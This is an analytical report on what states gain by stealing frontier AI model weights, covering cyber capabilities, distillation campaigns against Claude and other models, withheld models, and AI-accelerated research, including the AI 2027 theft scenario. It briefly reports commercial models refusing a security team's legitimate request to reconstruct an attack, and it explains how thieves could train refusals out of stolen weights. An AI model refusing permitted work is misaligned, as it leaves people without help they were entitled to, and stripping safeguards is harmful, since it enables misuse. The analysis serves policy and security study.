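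Cyberattacks provide an example. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected defenders, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without help. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this kind. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests support their finding. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

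A thief with Mythos Preview would therefore have had about five months' head start. Those months were probably more valuable than the same amount of time later, because defenders with early access used them to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone who waited for GLM-5.3 got a similar tool but faced better-protected targets.

Nevo is right that a thief bent on misuse has little reason to care about the developer's next model. But a free model with the same ability does matter, because the attacker could have used it instead. In that case, theft brings the harm forward by g, and the earlier harm may still be very bad if nobody has prepared for it. Theft can also cause harm that would never have happened if no developer publishes an equivalent model, or if defenders would have fixed the weakness before one was published.

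#### Results that outlast the lead

Three months with a better model might yield a weapon design or a rival's secrets, which the state would still have once an equally good model was free. The formula fits such cases poorly unless the free model could soon produce the same results. It works best for everyday uses such as office work, where a better answer is useful immediately.

#### Repeated theft and lasting access

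A state that steals every new model as soon as it comes out keeps its full lead. With a three-month gap, it stays 3.5 points ahead and gains 3.5 point-years every year, eight times as much as from a single theft. With a nine-month gap, it gains 10.5 point-years a year, less than three times as much as from a single theft. When the gap is short, a single theft is therefore nearly worthless, but lasting access to a company's network is still quite valuable.

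Lasting access is also cheaper per model, since the thief has to break in only once. It may include models the company hasn't released, which would be further ahead of the free ones. But the thief risks getting caught each time they copy another model. Banerjee says a company that discovers a theft might tighten its security so much that the attackers would have only one chance, though he suspects they would have many because security is hard.

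#### A thief with good laboratories of its own

The gain from stealing a model depends on the best model the state could otherwise have used, which may be better than any its companies have published. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it had the weights at least 12 days before everyone else. Z.ai's lead was longer. It gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the weights were public by mid-September.

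If China's laboratories have unreleased models one month ahead of their free ones, a three-month gap shrinks to two months, and V falls by more than half. American companies also have unreleased models, but those matter here only if the thief can reach them.

### Three thieves

#### A near-peer with strong laboratories

Stealing a public model would put China, for example, only a couple of months ahead in general ability, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. At 14 points a year, a two-month lead is worth about 0.2 point-years. But a large country may use AI so widely that each point-year is worth far more than the $100 million assumed above. At $1 billion per point-year, this lead would be worth nearly $200 million if the country had enough chips to use the model across its economy. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since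 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

The case for stealing is stronger in cybersecurity, where the gap is longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. China's intelligence services would need relatively few chips to exploit such an advantage.

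A near-peer might gain more from a company's research records than from its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* questions whether followers can compete cheaply by copying published ideas. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on computing for experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to find out what works even when they know roughly what the leaders did. Records of failed experiments could save them some of that work, and the savings would carry over to later models. China also has engineers who could use such records, as East Germany did in the industries where it was already close to the West.

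#### A middle power with chips but no frontier laboratory

Building is a poor option for this state. In the data Poleg uses in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, so few other countries have companies with experience of training at that scale. Waiting makes it cheaper to match a given model. If the computing required keeps halving about every eight months, it will fall by more than half in nine months. But the state would still have to hire a team and pay for its experiments, and by then it could probably download an equivalent model.

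A state that can afford a large data centre is realistically choosing between a subscription, an open-weight model and theft. Chips make theft more useful because the state could run the stolen model for a whole civil service or industry, but they don't extend the model's lead. At $100 million per point-year, stealing a model with a three-month lead would be worth $44 million, which is little for such a state.

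If the state distrusts Chinese models, perhaps because it fears hidden triggers, its best free alternative is Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind in early December, compared with 93 for Kimi. The formula squares this gap, so refusing to use Chinese models makes a stolen model almost four times as valuable. Good American open-weight models therefore reduce the incentive to steal for countries that won't use Chinese ones.

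Many middle powers also buy their chips from American companies and would risk losing that supply if the United States caught them stealing a model. For these states, the penalty could easily exceed the gain.

#### A poor state with neither

This state could run a stolen model for a small group on about $1 million of chips. The same chips would run a large open-weight model, so the theft again adds only the difference in quality between the two. Because the state has few users and little industry, a point-year might be worth $10 million. A three-month lead would then be worth about $4 million, less than the operation's $10 million cost.

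If the state can't afford even those chips, it can't run the stolen model, but it could eventually run a free one with similar performance. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release.

Price may matter more to such a state than quality. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. These figures reflect the developers' advertised prices, not the cost of running a stolen copy, but any very large model is expensive to run.

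Stealing a model is worthwhile for a poor state mainly when the state has one lucrative use for it that needs few chips, such as breaking into banks, and no open model is good enough for that use. North Korea, which already funds itself partly through cybercrime, could be in that position whenever closed models gain an important ability that open ones lack.

The state might also sell what it steals. Banerjee guesses that other countries might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model's weights, but doubts the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A buyer has to make the same calculation as a thief, and the model's lead shrinks while the two sides negotiate. If a model has a three-month lead and the sale takes six weeks, three quarters of its value to the buyer is gone by the time the files arrive.

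## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. American companies and agencies say Chinese developers have used it on a huge scale against American models. If it works well, a state has less reason to steal the weights, and a company that protects only its weights can still have much of their value copied.

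### How one model learns from another

A developer starts by choosing a skill for its own model (the student), such as fixing faulty software. It collects many tasks that require the skill, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, for example by running each repaired program to see if it works. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, much as in pre-training. For each answer, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

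Loss = −ln p(word 1) − ln p(word 2) − … − ln p(last word)

Each p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher wrote next. When every p is close to 1, the sum is close to zero, and the student would have written nearly the same answer.

Distillation used to have a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described training a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model assigns. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia, the student learns both numbers, whereas a student trained on the finished answer gets only "Canberra". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal enough for the original method. Someone who stole the weights could read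 every probability and use that method, so stolen weights would also make the model a better teacher.

The amount of text involved has grown quickly. Stanford Alpaca, a well-known public dataset from 2023, has about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion, according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*.

### Ordinary use, breach of terms and theft

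Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own flagship models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes such authorised uses from "adversarial" ones, though the forum is an industry body whose members have an interest in which uses count as adversarial. American companies also train on the output of Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

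Providers' terms have long forbidden customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor, so distilling a model for that purpose is a breach. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers usually breaks two rules. It is less clear whether this also breaks the law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, and suggests that a charge of unauthorised access might fit better when someone used false credentials.

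A distiller has to build a model from answers that the company sells to other people, while a thief who takes the weights gets a file the company never offered to anyone.

### What the student gets

When DeepSeek released its R1 model, it also trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares the models' scores. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the table counts only the 37 billion.

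| Model | Weights in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Mid-sized student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1, but the smallest did little better on GPQA than the 25% that random guessing would score. A developer therefore still needs a reasonably large model of its own, which it has to pre-train or download.

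Students also learn easy skills much better than hard ones. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small model from Meta solved fewer than 1% of a set of school-level word problems before distillation. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to 52–55%. On harder competition problems, training on worked solutions brought the student to only 12–16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone.

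A provider has some control over how much leaks, because it can summarize or hide the model's reasoning. In the same experiments, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, and generally less still from final answers. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation.

A distilled model may also recall facts less reliably and do worse on tasks outside the tests its developer had in mind. It usually lacks the teacher's safeguards, because the developer has no need to copy the teacher's refusals along with its skills.

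A White House memorandum of April 2026 concluded that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from because its developer can go on training it in other ways. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus into it.

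### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and asked it for politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents.

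Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief who wanted the new model's weights would have had to break in again or keep access to Anthropic's network.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and favours restrictions on selling them chips. But Lawfare reports that Google also described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

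Anthropic could count the questions but couldn't see how the companies used the answers. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150–400 billion tokens if each answer was 10,000–25,000 tokens long. That is many times the size of OpenThoughts 3 and could have noticeably improved their models. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which seems right for a company of its size, though a few billion well-chosen tokens can be useful. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

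Even 400 billion tokens would have cost only $20 million at $50 per million, the price Fortune gives for Claude Fable 5 in July. That is a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs, and the buyer can stop at any time.

### What the September advisory establishes

In a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. They said the six companies together took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

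The agencies say Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models at software engineering and customer service, and that StepFun wanted coding skills for its Step 4 model. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports the allegation that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. The agencies' entries for each company list models and skills but not the evidence for the allegations. Together with the American companies' disclosures, these entries make it very likely that large-scale distillation took place.

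Some details look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. DeepSeek later released new versions of R1 and V3, which might explain part of the confusion. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download. Mistakes like these are a reason not to rely on any single entry, though they don't refute the main allegation.

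The agencies' most important claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. According to its technical report, DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. That small share doesn't disprove the claim, because a token of good reasoning can teach a model far more than a token of ordinary web text. The agencies would need to show how much worse the models would have been without the American answers, and they give no estimate of this.

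They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The criticism is fair, but buying the data might not have added much. Even at $50 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy 112 billion tokens to double the figure. The figure also leaves out earlier research and hardware, which probably cost far more than the data.

The statement that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" does not imply that the government ordered the practice. Commercial motives are enough to explain it.

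### Beijing's reply and the dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its Ministry of Commerce said in July that they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

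The ministry has a point about American companies, but it doesn't answer the accusation about false accounts. A company that trains on an open-weight Chinese model is using something its developer gave away.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, is the most disputed case. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July, and Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, thinks nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, agrees that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher.

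The timing isn't quite as tight as Hancock suggests. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, then temporarily suspended it, so Moonshot might have had some access five weeks before K3 came out. That would be enough time to add Fable 5's answers to the training data at a late stage, but hardly enough for them to be the main source of K3's ability. The agencies could be right that Moonshot took the data, and Lambert could also be right that it made little difference.

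Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) defends K3 by pointing to its published design. Moonshot's technical report describes changes to the network that made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. This is good evidence that Moonshot did serious engineering, since a company can't get a new network design from Claude's answers, but it doesn't rule out distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled" and probably about six months behind the best closed models.

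### How much of China's progress it explains

The strongest technical argument against the agencies' "core" claim is that distilled answers mostly help at the start of post-training, when the student needs examples of good reasoning to imitate. After that, most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes this argument and adds that developers can skip the borrowed examples. DeepSeek did so with an experimental version of R1, which learned to reason by trial and error alone, though less efficiently.

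Lambert also points out that American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions. Chinese companies could hire their own experts, and use American models mainly because doing so is cheaper. On this view, losing access would raise their costs without stopping them. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as the use of reinforcement learning grows, but still expects it to help a lot when a company enters a field where it has little data.

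Just Security, by contrast, argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around the shortage of computing power that American chip controls are meant to create. It quotes the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, who calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. But Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Effective compute at the frontier has been growing about fifteenfold a year, so a threefold saving would equal about five months of progress. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the saving applies to all of training and that the companies have no other source of examples. But even one or two months would matter, because the best open-weight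 models trail the frontier by only about three months.

The evidence therefore supports Alperovitch's "part of the reason" much better than it supports "core".

### What a cheap copy does to the value of the weights

A distilled copy is one of the alternatives that a thief has to subtract when working out V. Let W be what the stolen weights would add beyond the best free model, s the share of W that a distilled copy would provide, and d the cost of making it. Then:

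V = W − (s × W − d)

In the earlier example with a six-month gap, W was $175 million and the theft had an expected net gain of $23 million. Suppose the state could get 60% of W by distilling the model for $20 million. The copy is worth $85 million after costs, so V falls to $90 million. With the same odds and penalties, theft now loses $3 million on average:

0.3 × 90 − 10 − 20 = −3

The 60% figure is invented. The open-weight gap also already includes some of this effect, because free Chinese models include whatever their developers learned from American ones. A state that downloads Kimi gets the benefit of Moonshot's distillation without doing any itself. Its own distillation reduces V further only if the state can do it faster or better than the companies that publish their models.

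Few states can copy a model through its answers. Distillation takes engineers who know how to select the data and fit it into their own training, and Lambert warns that training on answers from the wrong model can make the new model worse. China has such engineers. A poor state with a few dozen chips could run stolen weights more easily than it could distil a model, so the option of distilling reduces its incentive to steal much less than it reduces China's.

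Distillation also limits what a company gains by protecting its weights. Suppose a foreign rival could take $500 million of the company's sales with a stolen copy and $300 million with a distilled one. Perfect security for the weights would then save the company only $200 million in sales, unless it could also prevent distillation.

Weights remain worth protecting when the dangerous answers are ones the model normally refuses to give. A distiller who asks for help with a biological weapon should get a refusal, which teaches the student model nothing useful. Someone with the weights can train the refusals away and use whatever knowledge the weights contain. The advantage of having the weights is smaller for cyberattacks, because they require many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which providers sell to everyone.

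If providers stopped distillation, they could make theft more tempting. Suppose the open-weight gap grew from three months to five because Chinese developers could no longer distill the providers' models. V rises with the square of the gap, so a stolen model would be worth almost three times as much. Providers still have reason to stop distillation, because it costs them sales, but a company that does so should expect more attempts to steal its weights.

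### When nobody outside can ask questions

A state cannot distill a model that its developer keeps to itself, because it has no answers to collect. In that case s is zero and V equals W. W is also likely to be larger, since a withheld model may be further ahead of the free ones. Distillation therefore does not reduce the incentive to steal withheld models, which may be the ones a state wants most.

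A developer that gives access only to selected customers can check who they are and watch for unusual use far more easily than one with millions of subscribers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that holding back models like Claude Mythos would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, and would hurt small independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

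The evidence so far fits that view but doesn't prove it. Z.ai followed the restricted Mythos Preview only about five months later with a model that could also build exploits. It may have done this largely through its own work, but it may also have learned from GPT-5.5, another model with strong cyber abilities, which the American agencies accuse it of distilling.

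## Models kept from the public and models that do AI research

A company that sells access to a model can read its customers' questions, refuse to answer some and close accounts. A state with its own copy of the weights is free from these controls, and for secret work that freedom can matter more than the quality of the answers.

### What a copy allows and an account doesn't

An intelligence officer who asks an American company's model to summarise intercepted letters sends those letters to the company. If the officer's agency runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the agency sees the question or the answer.

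Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which sometimes blocks legitimate work. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's security team asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, and the models refused. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). A state with stolen weights could train the refusals away, and Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses.

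A foreign government can also lose its access to a model suddenly. According to Cain, Claude Fable 5 was suspended soon after its launch in June because of an American export-control order, and access returned only on 1 July. A ministry that relied on the model would have had to stop work or switch to another model.

Armed forces probably have the most use for a local copy. They keep their secret networks separate from the internet, so software on those networks can't send questions to a company's servers. Chinese forces can already download capable models for this purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report on Chinese models has an annex on Z.ai, under its other name Zhipu, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) reports an allegation that China uses distillation to power military applications.

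Open-weight models offer all of these freedoms too, so the freedoms add much to the value of a theft only if no open-weight model is good enough for the job.

A state might also steal a model to study the weaknesses of a system its rival relies on. Suppose a foreign defence ministry uses Claude to check its software for flaws. A state with the same weights could run millions of trials to learn which flaws Claude tends to miss, without the developer seeing the trials. A free model wouldn't work, because the state needs to know the weaknesses of the model the ministry uses. That knowledge stays useful for as long as the ministry keeps using the model, even if better models come out. But if the developer discovers the theft, it can replace the model and make the knowledge useless, so the state has to keep the theft secret.

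### Models that outsiders can't buy

Some models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, aren't sold to the public, so most states can't subscribe to them or use their answers to train other models.

Keeping a model from the public can greatly raise the value of stealing it, because that value grows with the square of the model's capability lead over the best free model. Suppose the best public model is three months ahead of the best free one, and the withheld model is another three months ahead. The withheld model's lead is then six months, so stealing it is worth four times as much as stealing the public one.

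Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is most worth stealing if it speeds up AI research. If OpenAI had a secret model that made its research five times as fast, a thief could put it to work in its own laboratories, which would make it "dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog" the leader. On this view a single theft could matter enormously. The argument has four premises:

1. The leading companies have models well ahead of anything public.
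2. A thief could run such a model on a useful scale.
3. Such models speed up AI research, so a head start grows.
4. The victim could not restore its lead in time.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

AI companies have better models than the ones they sell, since they have to finish and test a model before releasing it. The best public evidence on the size of the lead comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and saw results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with one big jump when Mythos arrived. With the unreleased models included, progress has clearly sped up.

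The lead may be short, though. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably other versions of them. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Adding three weeks to a three-month gap would raise the value of a theft by about half, which is useful but not enormous.

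The lead can be longer for particular skills. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the first open-weight model with similar skill at building exploits. There is no comparable public evidence that any company is many months ahead in general ability.

### Whether a thief has enough chips

A model that does research needs far more chips than one that answers analysts' questions. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. The Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026) writes in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any moment in August 2026.

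If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second without a break, 30,000 agents would write 1.5 million tokens per second. At the cautious rate assumed earlier for an H200 chip, about 107 tokens per second, they would need about 14,000 chips, which would cost about $560 million. China could get that many chips. A poor state with a few dozen chips could not run nearly as many agents, since 24 chips would support only about 50.

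The agents also need chips to test their ideas, and every chip that runs an agent is one fewer for experiments. China is short of chips for both. A thief who took only the weights would also lack some software. 吕 reports that Anthropic's agents give each other tasks and correct each other's mistakes through a shared messaging system, which the thief would have to build.

### Whether the models speed up research

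In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that a person sets the goal and supervises while Claude does most of the work from start to finish. For example, an engineer can give Claude the error report from a failed overnight data job and tell it to fix the problem. All of the work that Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

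IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own role, and Anthropic admits that the line between leading and collaborating is subjective. The rise since February is probably real, because a steady bias wouldn't produce it, but the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how fast research moves. If Claude leads a quarter of the work and people slow down the rest, the company may not move much faster.

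METR tried to estimate the speed-up directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

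Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that its research records would be valuable to a thief. The public figures also depend on the choice of data, with the speed-up falling from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

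The gains may also be narrower than they look. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Researchers also have to decide what to work on, and a computer can't check that choice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from November, found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

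Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases a harder objection on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggests that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the real figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. A model that handles only short tasks reliably can also save researchers a lot of time if they give it hundreds a day. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against AI replacing researchers soon than against AI speeding them up by half.

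### A thief with a quarter of the chips

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of how fast researchers find better algorithms. It treats research labour and the computing power for experiments as about equally important:

Research speed = √labour × √compute

Doubling both doubles the speed, while doubling only one raises it by about 41%. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need something like ten times as much research labour to double its overall progress, both for this reason and because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report that they do their own work about twelve times as fast.

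Suppose a state steals a model that raises research speed by 50%. The thief has as many researchers as the victim, but a quarter of the computing power. If the victim's speed without AI help is 1, the thief's is √1 × √0.25, or 0.5. The victim keeps its copy of the model, so it works at 1.5 with or without the theft.

| | Victim's speed | Thief's speed | Ground the thief loses each year |
|---|---|---|---|
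| No theft | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Theft, with the full speed-up | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Theft, with a quarter as many AI workers | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

At a speed of 1, a year of research produces one year of ordinary progress, which is what the victim would achieve in a year without AI. With the full speed-up, the thief gains a quarter of that, or three extra months of progress per year. If algorithmic progress ordinarily halves the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, three extra months reduce it by about 23%. This saving is slightly larger than the 20% from the single stolen idea in the earlier example, and is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a state that spends $2 billion on training.

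The thief probably wouldn't get the full speed-up, because with fewer chips it can run fewer copies. In Cotra's model, going 1.5 times as fast with the same compute takes 1.5², or 2.25, times the labour, so the AI does 1.25 times as much work as the human staff. A thief with the same human staff but a quarter of the chips might run a quarter as many AI workers, which would raise its total labour to about 1.31 times that of its staff alone. Its speed would then be √1.31 × 0.5, or about 0.57 times the developer's speed without AI, compared with 0.5 without the stolen model. It would gain less than one month of progress per year.

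The gain is smaller still if the thief already has a useful model of its own. 吕 reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the two weeks' work of getting another of the company's models to run on Chinese chips. If the thief's own model already made its research 30% faster, the full speed-up from the stolen one would raise that only to 40%, adding a little over a month of progress per year.

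A much stronger model would change the result. With Banerjee's fivefold speed-up and enough chips to run the model, the thief would go from 0.5 to 2.5 years of ordinary progress per year, a gain that could fairly be called enormous. But the victim would be making 5 years of progress per year, so the thief still wouldn't leapfrog it.

Chips become more important as AI takes over more of the research. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only computing power limits the pace. The number of AI workers would then depend on chips, as the number of experiments already does, so a thief with a quarter of the victim's chips would work at a quarter of the victim's speed instead of half.

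The formula understates the thief's prospects in one way, because it treats both sides' problems as equally hard. The thief is further behind and so has easier discoveries left to make, some of which the victim may already have published or built into a product. Followers often catch up for this reason, though they could also do so without the stolen weights.

### Whether the victim could get its lead back

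A victim whose research is speeding up can restore its lead just by continuing to develop its next model, since it still has its own copy of the stolen one. According to dprkay's figures, Anthropic's models have recently improved by about 29 points a year on the company's version of Epoch's index. At that pace, a stolen model is about 7 points out of date after three months, twice as much as at the 14 points a year assumed earlier. So the acceleration that makes a research model worth stealing also makes the stolen copy go out of date faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which favors the victim in this respect.

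The victim might still be too late if the thief sabotaged its research or needed only a few months with the model to do lasting damage. The victim would also lose its lead if it chose to stop development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that in 2027 an AI company will probably have systems good enough to replace all its human researchers, and they want developers to pause or slow down before then. Suppose the victim pauses with a lead of six months of ordinary progress. A thief working at 0.5 times the ordinary pace would need a year to catch up. If the theft raised that pace to 0.75, the thief would need eight months. The victim could then pause for four months less before losing its lead, though the difference would be smaller if the thief could run only a few copies.

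This seems to be the best case for the fourth premise. A country that plans to keep racing can recover fairly quickly from the theft of one model, but a country that hopes to slow down loses some of the time it had to do so safely.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known description of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress. Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February 2027. They had considered stealing a weaker model earlier but held off because the theft might have led OpenBrain to tighten its security before a better one was ready. The accompanying security forecast assumes that OpenBrain's security is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, enough to stop criminals and many insiders but not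 a determined state.

The theft doesn't put China ahead of the United States, because OpenBrain has more chips and keeps improving its models. But it leaves China close behind, and OpenBrain's leaders and the American government later cite this as a reason not to slow down. The scenario is therefore fairly consistent with the calculation above, even though its stolen model is much stronger.

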